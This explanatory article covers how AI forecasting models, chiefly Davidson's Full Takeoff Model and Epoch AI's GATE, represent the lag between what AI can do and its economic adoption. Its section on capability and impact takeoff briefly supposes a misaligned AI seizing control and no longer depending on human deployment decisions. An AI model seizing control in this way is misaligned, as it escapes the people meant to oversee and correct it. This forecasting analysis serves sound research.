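# How AI timeline and takeoff models represent the lag between capability and economic use

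## What separates an AI that can do a task from an economy that uses it?

Transformative AI usually means AI that would change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Researchers try to forecast its arrival using expert surveys, projections of computing power, economic models and scenarios. All of these methods involve two dates. The capability date is when AI could do a given share of the economy's tasks, and the impact date is when AI actually does them, or when this shows up in output figures. The lag between these dates has two parts. The deployment lag runs from when AI can do a task to its first real use for that task, and the adoption lag runs from that first use to use in most of the places where it would be profitable.

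Forecasters do not always make clear whether they are predicting when AI will have a capability or when that capability will affect the economy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (RAND, 2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues observe that computer scientists typically forecast the capability, while economists forecast its economic effects. So a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

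A large 2023 survey of AI researchers is weak evidence for any particular length of lag. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues note that full automation requires deployment as well as capability, but they also count the 69-year gap among the effects of question wording. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) takes the survey's framing effects as a sign that most experts have not thought much about such forecasts.

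### One task, from capability to output

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a task, which is a type of work, from an instance, which is a single performance of that task. In the paper's example, reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one particular contract is an instance.

The lag begins when an AI system can do the task, but that date is hard to establish. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that we can learn very little about the practice of law from this score, because the exam rewards recall of subject matter and leaves out skills that are hard to test in a standard format. A capability date based on exam results may be well before the date when a lawyer would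 agree that the system can review a contract.

Price can also keep a capable AI out of use. If the computing needed to review a contract costs more than a lawyer's time, no firm will use the AI, however good its review. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, a firm assigns each instance of a task to labour or capital, whichever is cheaper, and AI counts as capital. Replacing everyone who reviews contracts also takes enough computing power to run a great many copies of the system at once. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) builds this requirement into the milestones of the Full Takeoff Model, though the computing power for running AI is rarely the constraint in the model's simulations.

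Once an AI can do a task, someone still has to build a product that uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them) and diffusion (the social process by which use spreads). In an example from a review in the legal journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion is law firms adopting the tool in large numbers. Building the product is slow partly because much of what organisations know is unwritten, such as which clauses a particular client will never accept, and partly because products can fail in ways that testing misses. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis from the health software company Epic, which seemed highly accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already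 prescribed antibiotics, so the test data contained the answer. The deployment lag for contract review ends when a firm relies on the tool for a real contract.

Adoption happens one instance of a task at a time, and the same firm often uses an AI tool for some contracts but not others. The number of users can therefore overstate how much work is done with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that this use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, because most people used it rarely. Use has grown a good deal since, but the share of people who use a tool still differs from the share of work they do with it, and economic models use the share of work.

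A firm that adopts AI may still gain little. If the AI reads a contract in a minute but the contract then waits a week for a partner's approval, the client notices no change. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) divides the use of AI in organisations into three stages: augmentation, in which AI helps with single tasks inside the existing workflow; automation; and reconstruction, in which the organisation redesigns the workflow. Augmentation spreads quickly because it requires no redesign, but bottlenecks elsewhere in the unchanged workflow limit its gains. The standard historical parallel is electricity. Factory owners who installed electric motors saw no great gain in efficiency until they rearranged whole factories around the production line, and the benefit did not appear in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station.

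The last lag is in the statistics. To a first approximation, a cost saving on one task raises measured productivity by the size of the saving times the task's share of all spending. If contract review made up a thousandth of spending and became 30% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.03%, which is too little to detect. The effect becomes visible only when many tasks have become cheaper. Some of it will never appear, because gross domestic product (GDP) largely excludes what people do with AI at home.

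These steps can overlap or happen out of order. Products improve because people use them, and one firm can be redesigning its sales department around AI while its lawyers are still trying out a chatbot. But an impact date requires all of the steps to have happened for a large share of the economy's tasks, while a capability date requires only the beginning of the process.

### Tasks, bottlenecks and effective compute

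Many forecasts start from effective compute, which is computing power, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with half the operations, each operation counts double. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth, cites studies in which the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months, so effective compute would grow quickly even if nobody bought another chip. Forecasters who use this approach assume that AI trained with more effective compute can do more tasks, and they draw a curve relating the two. They use the curve to estimate when AI will be able to do a task, but it doesn't include how long businesses such as law firms would take to adopt the AI.

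Economists use a task-based model to estimate how automation affects output. It treats the economy's output as the joint product of many tasks, each done by people or machines and weighted by what the economy spends on it. How much output rises when machines take over some tasks depends on how well one task can substitute for another, which is usually not very well. For example, reviewing a thousand contracts is of little use if nobody has negotiated them. The tasks that are still slow therefore limit total output, however cheap the automated ones become. Economists call this limit a bottleneck, or the Baumol effect.

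An example adapted from Davidson shows how much using AI could raise output. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks and 100 workers, one on each. AI becomes able to do 50 of the tasks and takes them over at once. The displaced workers move to the other 50 tasks, which now have two workers each and produce twice as much. If AI also at least doubles output on its own 50 tasks, the economy's total output at least doubles. This is a reasonable assumption, since firms probably wouldn't have handed those tasks to AI otherwise. In general, if AI does a share x of tasks, output rises to at least 1/(1 − x) times its old level, which here is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

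Now suppose the technology is the same but firms adopt only a fifth of its possible uses. AI then does 10% of tasks, workers spread over the remaining 90%, and output is multiplied by at least 1/(1 − 0.1) = 1.11. The minimum gain falls from 100% to 11%. It falls proportionally more than use does because each additional task AI takes over frees workers to spread over fewer remaining tasks. The gap widens as AI improves. If AI could do 90% of tasks, full use would multiply output by at least 10, and one-fifth use by at least 1.22.

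These are minimum figures. AI may do far more of the automated tasks than people did, in which case the gain depends on how much the remaining human tasks limit total output. Davidson's best guess at that limit gives a maximum output of 1/(1 − x)³ times the old level, where x is the share of tasks automated. That is 8 times the old output at 50% automation and 1.37 times at 10%. The example also leaves out machinery and buildings, and assumes workers can change jobs instantly.

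The example also simplifies by treating a fifth of the uses of half the tasks as a tenth of the tasks. Korinek and colleagues build the same simplification into their model, where a contract reviewed with AI and one reviewed without it are separate items that substitute for each other no better than two different tasks would. This is a strong assumption, because a client may not care who or what read the contract. If clients don't care, cheap AI reviews can make up for scarce human ones, and partial adoption holds the economy back less than the example implies.

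### Where a forecast can put the lag

A forecaster can build part of the lag into the definition of the milestone. Davidson's milestones concern tasks that AI could "readily" automate, meaning that the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and that organisations could complete them within one year if they made them a priority. If adapting an AI system to contract review would take three years, the task does not yet count. Such a milestone falls later than the date when AI is first capable of the tasks, but it can still fall well before the impact date because organisations may have other priorities.

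A model can also represent the lag as a separate parameter. Korinek and colleagues multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by the share of instances in which people use it for those tasks. If AI affects 30% of tasks and people use it in 40% of instances, it is used for 12% of the economy's work. This approach has the advantage of transparency, because a reader who thinks 40% is too high can change that figure without changing the assumptions about what AI can do.

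Other models slow the economy in different ways. Epoch AI's model has no delay between what AI can do and what it does, but it makes it costly to expand capital quickly and lets the user choose whether displaced workers move to other tasks or leave the labour force. These frictions also delay the impact date, but they represent the building of data centres and the movement of workers, not, for example, a law firm's hesitation to adopt a tool already on the market.

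Finally, forecasters can run the model without a lag and correct the results by judgement. Davidson adjusted his simulated results by eye for deployment delays and other omissions. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also give dates based on their own judgement alongside their model's output. The model leaves out the automation of the general economy, among other things, and one of the forecasters shortens the expected time to superintelligence partly for that reason. Judgement can account for considerations that no equation covers. But forecasters usually make a single correction for several omissions at once, so a reader who disagrees only about the lag can't adjust it separately.

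Forecasters can combine these methods, as Davidson does, or use none of them. Leaving the lag out can amount to assuming it is zero. A model that counts AI's output on a task as soon as AI can do it has a lag of zero, so its capability and impact dates are the same. Davidson lists this among the limitations of the Full Takeoff Model. If a forecast gives only a capability date, readers who treat it as the impact date are themselves assuming a lag of zero.

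The lag affects how quickly AI transforms the economy as well as when it does so. Capability takeoff is the time between a low and a high level of AI ability, and impact takeoff is the time between a low and a high level of actual economic effect. If AI can do 20% of tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2036, a constant lag of five years means the economic effects run from 2035 to 2041, so impact takeoff starts later but still takes six years. If the lag is instead eight years for the early systems and two for the late ones, both effects arrive in 2038, and impact takeoff takes no time. Davidson expects weaker AI to face longer lags than stronger AI, the same pattern as in the second example.

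Forecasts fall into three families, which handle this lag differently. Compute-centric takeoff models, such as the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, project effective compute, convert it into the share of tasks that AI can do, and feed the resulting growth back into AI development. Task-based economic models with an adoption rate start from assumed paths for what AI can do and how widely people use it, then calculate the effects on output, wages and jobs. Scenario forecasts, such as AI 2027 and the later AI Futures Model, set out a sequence of milestones in AI's abilities. AI 2027 also narrates the events around them.

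## How does the Full Takeoff Model treat deployment?

The Full Takeoff Model extends the forecast in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, usually called Bio Anchors. Bio Anchors draws on comparisons with brains and on trends in machine learning to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. It then projects spending on the largest training run, the computing power a dollar buys, and the efficiency of algorithms. In this forecast, transformative AI arrives when the three together are enough for the required training run.

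Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) gives Cotra's definition of transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. World output has been growing by about 3% a year, so this means growth of about 30%. Although the definition describes an economic effect, the forecast gives the date when a developer can first afford the training run. The calculation leaves out the time firms need to build and adopt products. Cotra's median date was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project.

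Davidson kept Cotra's method for estimating the training requirement but changed the milestone to AGI, which he defines as AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks. This milestone describes an ability, so the definition and the date now match. Unlike Bio Anchors, his model also accounts for how AI that can do only some tasks may already speed up AI research and enlarge the economy that funds it. Deployment therefore matters again, because AI has to be in use to have these effects.

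### From effective compute to a share of tasks

The model moves forward in small steps of time. At each step it first calculates the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Here "software" means the number of operations with 2020 algorithms needed to match one operation with today's algorithms. Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year and the other two at 40% each. Effective compute then grows at 110% a year (compounded continuously) and rises a millionfold in about 13 years.

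The second step converts effective compute into a share of cognitive tasks. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. For a plumber, this includes diagnosing a leak but not the purely physical part of the repair. The model weights each task by its share of what people earned in 2020. Davidson's best guess is that AI needs 10³² operations of effective compute to perform 20% of these tasks and 10³⁶ to perform all of them. This 10,000-fold difference is the effective FLOP gap. He estimates the requirements for other percentages using a rule he calls hacky.

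The 20% starting point is a convenient choice. A single success such as self-driving cars could bring AI to 5% of the work, and at 50% the economy might already be transforming. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it went to labour, so AI that took over 20% of the work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

There is little evidence about the size of the gap. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might cross the gap. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence among humans suggest two orders of magnitude or fewer, but they rely on a single scale of intelligence, whereas AI is far better at some tasks than at others. Davidson considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

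Takeoff time is the gap divided by the speed of crossing it. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give three rough cases. Crossing a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude at 1.3 a year takes about three years. In the aggressive case, crossing one order of magnitude at two a year takes half a year. In the conservative case, crossing eight orders of magnitude at half an order of magnitude a year takes 16 years.

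The speed depends partly on when investors take notice, which Davidson calls "wake-up". His best guess is that this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. (A footnote in the edition on the website of Open Philanthropy, the funder that published the report, gives a threshold of 3%.) Labour and capital in hardware research grow by about 4% a year before wake-up and 17% a year after it. Labour in software research grows by 20% a year before and 25% after. After wake-up, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run also triples each year until it reaches a cap.

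AI's potential triggers wake-up, whether or not anyone is using it. Davidson mentions two ways the funding might arrive, but models neither in detail: AI companies could reinvest their revenue, or impressive demonstrations could attract outside investors. The difference matters for the lag because only revenue requires customers. If wake-up depends on revenue, slow adoption would delay it, which the model cannot represent.

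The last step is feedback. As AI takes over tasks in software and hardware research, effective compute grows faster. As it takes over tasks in the wider economy, output rises, and with it the money available for chips. For the wider economy, the *Takeoff speeds report* gives a simplified equation:

Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1 − f)) × C^(0.5f)

Y is world output, K is physical capital, L is human labour, C is the effective compute that runs AI systems, and f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI does. Output depends on capital and human labour when f is 0, and on capital and AI when f is 1. AI adds 0.5 × f × the growth rate of C to the growth rate of output. If C grows at 100% a year, AI adds 30 percentage points to growth once it does 60% of cognitive tasks. The full model has stronger bottlenecks, so AI would have to do a larger share of tasks there to add the same amount.

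The lag between capability and use would appear in f, which the equation defines as the share of tasks that AI does. The simulation instead sets f to the share of tasks that AI could readily automate. If firms used AI for only half of those tasks, AI's contribution to growth in the equation would halve.

### The year inside "readily"

AI passes Davidson's test of "readily" only if organisations could adapt to it profitably within a year by making that a priority.

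Suppose that in 2030 an AI system can write presentations, but only from a plan in a special format, and that a consulting firm would need three years to reorganise its work around such plans. The simulation does not count the task as automated. In 2032 a better system can work from rough notes, and the firm would need eight months to put it to use. The simulation then counts the task and adds the extra output at once, even though a firm that started immediately would take eight months to finish.

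The definition accounts for long delays by requiring better AI rather than by including the time firms need to finish adapting. The simulation therefore leaves out up to a year of adaptation.

Davidson defines the necessary deployment lag as the time organisations would need to adopt AI if they made it a priority, and the actual deployment lag as the time they take. Both include AI's spread through the economy as well as its first use, because his milestones concern whole tasks, wherever people do them. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists some obstacles that could keep AI out of use after it passes the test, such as regulation, resistance from incumbents, and the small effort of fitting it into a workflow. The simulation includes none of these, which is Davidson's reason for reading its compute thresholds as thresholds for what AI can "readily" do.

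Davidson also sets aside the price of running AI. Around 2022, a chip that performed about 10¹⁴ operations a second cost about $1 an hour to rent. A common estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵, so computing power equal to a brain's would have cost about $10 an hour. Davidson infers that AI will usually be cheaper than a person as soon as it can do a task. He allows that the first systems able to do valuable work might be very expensive to run, and says that in that case tracking when automation becomes profitable would be more meaningful.

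The simulation adds no lag, but the one-year rule changes its results by narrowing the effective FLOP gap. People can automate a great deal with simple tools if they have enough time to reorganise their work. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a January 2023 post about the draft report, Davidson suggests that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, using methods that come nowhere near automating everything. The one-year rule excludes AI that would need decades of reorganisation. To reach the 20% mark, AI must therefore fit into jobs more or less as they are, and AI that can do that may not be far from doing the whole job.

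The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with 100 small tasks that combine into larger ones, such as giving a presentation. Each large task needs 90 of the small ones, and AI is no practical help with a large task until it can do 80 of those 90. If AI masters the small tasks in random order, it can't help with a typical large task until it can do about 89 of the 100. Full automation follows soon after. Practical obstacles therefore delay the start of automation much more than its end, which narrows the gap between them.

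A narrower gap makes takeoff faster, but it also makes AGI arrive later if the compute needed for AGI stays the same. The AI that can do 20% of tasks comes later, so it has less time to speed up research. When Davidson narrowed the gap in the model, takeoff shortened by two years and full automation was delayed by about three, according to the January 2023 post. How strictly a forecaster defines "readily" can therefore change both the capability date and the length of takeoff.

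Davidson's argument for a narrow gap is somewhat circular. He reasons that organisations have no time to reorganise because even a wide gap would take less than 20 years to cross. But the crossing is short partly because the gap is narrow. If it took many decades, firms could rebuild their work around weaker AI, and he should use a wider gap. He gives the lack of time to reorganise a weight of four out of five among the evidence on the gap, but doesn't say by how many orders of magnitude it narrows the gap.

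### Delays the model includes and leaves out

The model includes some delays, mostly in chip production. A better algorithm can run on every existing chip as soon as someone finds it, but a better chip design is no use until a factory makes the chips, which may first require new equipment. The simulation therefore tracks the existing stock of chips separately from each year's production. It also has an optional delay between designing a chip and starting to manufacture it.

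Research spending also takes time to have an effect. In the model, hardware progress depends on all the research done so far, so a sudden rise in annual spending changes the total only gradually. According to Davidson, if growth in annual spending jumps from 5% to 17% a year, the cumulative total takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year. Physical capital is another limit, since machines and equipment do a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson's rough guess is that unlimited AGI without any new capital would raise world output only about sixfold.

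The model includes no similar delay for an office or hospital that has to learn to use AI, or for workers who have to change tasks. When AI takes over a task, the model assumes that the people who did it move at once to other tasks and are fully productive there. In reality they might need retraining, or might never make the move. Fewer people would then be working on better AI than the model assumes, and the dates would be later than it predicts. Davidson thinks this matters most if AI replaces whole jobs, because people who lose only part of a job can carry on with the rest.

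Leaving out the lag is perhaps not a serious problem for the capability date. Davidson expects short lags in AI research and chip production, which face less regulation and distrust because they don't deal with the public. The rest of the economy affects AI progress in the model mainly by providing money for chips. But the omission is serious for output, because an output figure is supposed to measure adoption across the rest of the economy.

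### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson mainly measures capability takeoff, in years from the 20% milestone to the 100% milestone. The *Takeoff speeds report* measures impact takeoff by the growth of world output. One measure is how long annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. Another, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, compares how long successive doublings of output take. If output doubles in eight years and then again in two, the ratio is four. Davidson calls a ratio of four or more a fast takeoff. The ratio was below two for all five doublings since 1913.

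Tom Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff, but he trusts his forecasts of capability takeoff more. To forecast impact, he would have to add assumptions about regulation, scarce equipment, and integrating AI into firms, all of which could vary by industry. However, nobody can observe the capability measure directly, because statistical agencies publish output figures but not the share of tasks that AI could readily automate. The model reports both kinds of measure, but its impact measures ignore deployment delays.

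The lag can make takeoff look faster or slower, depending on where the measurement starts and ends, according to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy edition. If both ends are capabilities, lags slow takeoff down, because early AI systems do less to help develop later ones. If both ends are impacts, lags may speed it up, since Davidson expects them to be shorter for stronger AI. If the measurement starts with an impact and ends with a capability, takeoff also looks faster, because the lag delays only the start.

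The third case matters most for safety. It concerns the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI capable of killing everyone. Davidson expects this interval to be many years shorter than the model predicts, and plausibly negative. If it is negative, the dangerous AI would exist before the economic effect appeared, and a government that waited for output figures to show a large effect would act too late.

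In the January 2023 post, Davidson estimates the length of both kinds of takeoff. He expects about three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. If developers succeed in aligning AI, meaning that it does what they intend, he expects about ten years between its actual use in 20% of economic tasks and its use in more than 95%. He argues that deployment will take longer because new technologies usually take decades to affect growth noticeably, workers and organisations that AI threatens to replace will try to block it, and people will be reluctant to hand over important decisions even to AI they have good reason to trust.

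If capability takes three years to go from 20% of tasks to all of them, and use takes ten years to go from 20% to nearly all, the lag must be about seven years longer for the last tasks than for the first. Davidson doesn't state this implication, and it is hard to reconcile with his expectation that stronger AI will face shorter lags. Both could be true if people are most reluctant to hand over the last tasks, such as running a government, and that reluctance outweighs the advantages of better AI.

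Davidson says he is not confident in the ten-year figure and gives reasons it could be too long. AI companies might keep their best systems for their own research and then release superhuman AI all at once. Such AI might also be good at getting past obstacles to deployment, for example by honestly persuading regulators that wider use would cure diseases. If AI is not aligned, he expects impact takeoff to be faster than capability takeoff, because AI that seized control would no longer depend on humans deciding where to use it.

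### The simulated results and the correction by hand

To allow for uncertainty, Davidson and his collaborators ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. For most inputs, Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fell between the first two and half between the last two. They drew the compute needed for AGI from a slightly modified version of Cotra's distribution. Some inputs were correlated, so when investment grew quickly in one area of AI, it tended to grow quickly in the others.

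They also redrew the inputs, except the compute needed for AGI, whenever these implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

The table compares the simulated results with Davidson's own estimates, which he adjusted for what the model leaves out. The takeoff times assume that full capability arrives before 2100. Each column is ranked separately, so a row does not describe a single simulated future.

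| Percentile | Simulated takeoff, in years | Davidson's adjusted takeoff, in years | Simulated year of full capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2029 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2032 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 | 2043 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 | 2070 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 | 2100 or later |

The deployment lag is zero in all 10,000 runs, so none of the simulated range, from 0.8 to 12.5 years, comes from uncertainty about deployment. Although the range is wide, it includes no case in which firms are slow to adopt AI.

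Davidson made two adjustments by hand. He added about ten percentage points to the probability that takeoff lasts less than a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in AI's abilities. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, to allow for delays in using AI for AI research, delays in moving workers to other tasks, and the unmodelled work of developing AI, such as gathering data. The two adjustments almost cancel at the median, which moves from 2.9 to 3 years, but the 10th percentile falls from 0.8 to 0.3 years and the 90th rises from 12.5 to 20.

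The 30% concerns capability takeoff, and the deployment delays it includes are those within AI research, which Davidson expects to be short. Using it to estimate how slowly the economy will adopt AI would therefore be a mistake. It also combines those delays with two other problems, and Davidson doesn't say how much each contributes. It excludes deliberate slowdowns, such as developers holding back a system for more than six months because they fear a catastrophe.

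The missing lag has a much larger effect on the model's figures for world output. Ten years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks, the median doubling time of output is 21.1 years, or growth of about 3.3% a year. Five years before, it is 8.4 years, or about 9%. Two years before, it is 2.4 years, or about 33%, and one year before, it is 0.7 years, or about 170%.

On these figures, explosive growth begins about two years before AI can do all cognitive tasks. That would require firms to use each new system almost as soon as it existed, while more capable ones were on the way. Davidson warns in a footnote that the growth rates are very probably too high because the model omits deployment lags. He adjusted his takeoff estimates for the omission but published no corrected growth rates. The model's output figures are best read as what would happen if nothing slowed adoption.

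### How the dates have changed since 2023

When Davidson published the report in June 2023, its median date of 2043 was ten years earlier than the date he derived from Bio Anchors for the same milestone. Both forecasts used the same distribution for the compute needed. The difference came from the use of AI to help develop AI, higher spending on training, and the option to compensate for a smaller training run by running the AI for longer.

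One criticism was that 2043 was still too early, because adding researchers speeds up research less than Davidson assumed. Researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and some steps have to wait for earlier ones. The model represents this by raising research input to a power, λ, that is less than 1. Doubling the number of researchers raises effective input by 62% if λ is 0.7, but by only 7% if λ is 0.1. With the other inputs at their best-guess values, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years.

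An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* contains a partial reply. If much of the past research effort was wasted, the rest must have been more productive than it seemed, because the progress still happened. These two corrections cancel exactly as long as spending grows at a steady rate. They cause a delay only when spending growth speeds up, as it does after wake-up. A low λ also makes fast thinking more valuable, because one AI working at 1,000 times human speed avoids the losses that come from 1,000 researchers working in parallel. By the appendix's formula, that speed is worth a factor of 10 when λ is two thirds and about 500 when λ is 0.1. Anyone who lowers λ therefore has reason to raise two other inputs, and the delay may be less than five years.

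In December 2025, the AI Futures Project reported that the Full Takeoff Model had originally predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's own settings, but that computing power and algorithms had since improved faster than he expected. With updated inputs, the model gave median AGI dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

These are still capability dates, because better data on chips and algorithms don't add the missing lag between capability and economic use. The omission matters more now than it did in 2023, when the model's forecast was that full capability was 20 years away. A five-year lag would have made the wait for economic effects a quarter longer then, but it would double the wait if full capability is only five years away.

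## What does the GATE model have in place of an adoption lag?

Epoch AI published GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, in March 2025, with a website where anyone can change the settings. It starts from the same idea as the Full Takeoff Model, that more effective compute lets AI do more tasks, but its economy is more detailed than Davidson's. Each year someone has to decide how to split the world's output between consumption, ordinary machines and buildings, and AI. Despite this detail, GATE has no adoption lag. It slows the economy in other ways, but none of them covers the time a firm takes to start using a tool that already works.

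### How investment becomes automation

GATE has three modules. The first calculates effective compute from investment in chips and research. The second uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers", which are running copies of an AI system that each do as much of a task as one person. The third calculates world output from digital workers, people and capital, and part of that output is reinvested in AI.

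A single imaginary decision-maker, which economists call a social planner, runs the whole economy. The planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides computing power between training new AI systems and running existing ones. It tries to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over time, counting next year's consumption 5% less than this year's. By default the planner has perfect foresight, so in 2025 it already knows how much effective compute every task will need and can build data centres years before they pay off.

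One function links compute to tasks:

f(C) = f₀, if C is below T/10^Δ

f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [log C − log(T/10^Δ)] / Δ, if C is between T/10^Δ and T

f(C) = 1, if C is above T

C is AI's capability in effective FLOP, f₀ is the share of tasks that AI can do at the start, T is the effective compute needed for all tasks, and Δ is the width of the effective FLOP gap in orders of magnitude. Logarithms are to base ten. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at f₀ until C reaches the bottom of the gap. It then rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in C until it reaches 100%.

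By default f₀ is 10% and T is 10^36.5. The largest training run at the start of 2025 took about 5 × 10^25 operations, or 10^25.7, which leaves 10.8 orders of magnitude to full automation. Epoch AI gives 55% of that distance to the gap, so Δ is 5.94 and the share starts to rise at 10^30.56. When C is 10^32, the share is

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (32 − 30.56)/5.94 ≈ 0.32

so AI can do about 32% of tasks.

C is larger than the training run because an AI system can do harder tasks if it computes for longer on each one. By default in GATE, it can use up to 100,000 times the minimum computing power on a task, which has the same effect as making the training run about 300 times larger. A run of 10^29.5 operations is therefore enough for a C of 10^32.

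Time does not appear in the function. As soon as the training run is large enough, AI can do 32% of tasks.

### When a task enters production

The planner can assign digital workers to a task as soon as AI can do it, and only has to decide whether the computing power would be more valuable on another task or in training. Digital workers replace people one for one, so the amount of work done on such a task is the number of people plus the number of digital workers. Tasks that AI can't do have no digital workers.

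The price of running AI can therefore keep people in work for a while. Suppose the task at the 32% mark is contract review. After a training run of 10^29.5 operations, AI can do it only by using the full 100,000 times the minimum computing power. With the default settings, one digital contract reviewer then needs about 7 × 10^22 operations a year, and the chips cost about $70,000 at early-2025 prices. The planner may well leave much of the reviewing to lawyers. After a training run of 10^32 operations, the minimum is enough and the chips cost less than a dollar. Long before then, the planner will have put AI on contract review in every law firm in the world. The model includes no delay for firms to hear about the tool, test it on old cases, persuade their partners or rewrite their procedures.

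Davidson's milestones exclude tasks that organisations would need more than a year to hand over. GATE's function has no such condition and allows for slow adoption only in its starting point. Epoch AI based the initial 10% on the share of world output that went to computing, which had reached about 0.1% by the 2000s, and on an estimate of how far automation changed the content of work between 1987 and 2017. Both measure what firms had actually automated, so the curve starts from a level of use and then rises with ability. A task that AI could already do in 2025 but that firms had not handed over therefore counts in GATE as beyond AI's ability.

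### What the frictions delay

GATE's strongest brake is the cost of expanding the stock of chips quickly. With the default settings, the cost of new chips as a multiple of their normal price is

[(1 + 2g)⁴ − 1] / 8g

where g is the yearly addition as a share of the existing stock. Adding a tenth in a year costs about a third more than normal. Adding a half costs nearly four times as much, and doubling the stock costs ten times as much. The "2" in the formula stands for two years, roughly the time it takes to build a chip factory. Ordinary capital is much easier to expand, and doubling it in a year costs only half as much again.

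These costs resemble a real part of the lag, since AI cannot review all the world's contracts until there are enough chips to run it. But they apply to building chips, and the lag also affects existing chips. GATE's planner can move chips between tasks freely, and software improvements reach every chip at once. The costs also miss some physical delays. GATE assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, and Epoch AI says this is one reason for the model's unrealistic results. Benzell and Fradkin (2025), in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode by two economists, object that full automation would require replacing most of today's machinery with different kinds. Fradkin compares this to the car fleet, which is still not all electric.

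GATE can treat displaced workers in two extreme ways. By default, people whose task AI has taken over move to other tasks immediately and at no cost. In the alternative, nobody ever changes tasks. The choice matters because the tasks AI cannot do limit output, and moving workers to those tasks raises the limit. For example, if AI supplies unlimited work on 30% of tasks and the stock of ordinary capital stays the same, GATE's default equations allow output to rise by at most 80% when displaced workers move and at most 43% when they don't.

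The version in which workers cannot move resembles a permanent form of the delay while a redundant contract reviewer retrains for another job. It leaves out the delay before the firm makes the reviewer redundant, which can matter more. If every displaced worker could move instantly but firms used AI for only half of the tasks it could do, the maximum gain in the same example would be 31%, so halving adoption reduces output more than preventing all workers from moving.

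The research wedge, an optional add-on, represents companies' reluctance to pay for research that competitors can copy. The planner acts as if research on chips and algorithms earned only a fraction of its true return, an eighth by default, and never corrects this estimate. Chips and algorithms therefore improve more slowly, so AI becomes capable of each task later. Once AI can do a task, the wedge has no further effect on how soon anyone uses AI for it.

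Another add-on makes the planner uncertain how far automation will go. In the version that Epoch AI's researchers tested, the planner sees a 50% chance that AI will eventually do all tasks and a 50% chance that it will stop at 30% of them. The planner can't tell which will happen until AI reaches 30%, and any progress beyond that settles the question at once. Investors in data centres may hesitate because of similar uncertainty. But a hospital considering a diagnostic tool needs to know whether it is safe on its own wards, which it can learn from trials and other hospitals' experience but not from a larger training run.

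A user of the website who expects slow adoption can only represent it by making AI weaker or computing more expensive. Raising T, for example, delays both when AI can do a task and when the planner uses it, so it adds no lag between the two.

### The results and the world since

In June 2025 the economist Andrei Potlogea and the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho, who both worked on the model, published some of its results in *AI and explosive growth redux*. In the default run, growth exceeds 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and becomes explosive, meaning above 30% a year, at 50% to 70% of tasks. When Potlogea and Ho (2025) combined the wedge, the uncertainty and the ban on workers changing tasks, growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, about the highest rate that East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century, and it still became explosive around full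 automation.

The default run also gives very early dates, with world output growing by 23% in 2027. The optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. With the wedge and the uncertainty switched on, optimal investment is still about 15% of world output.

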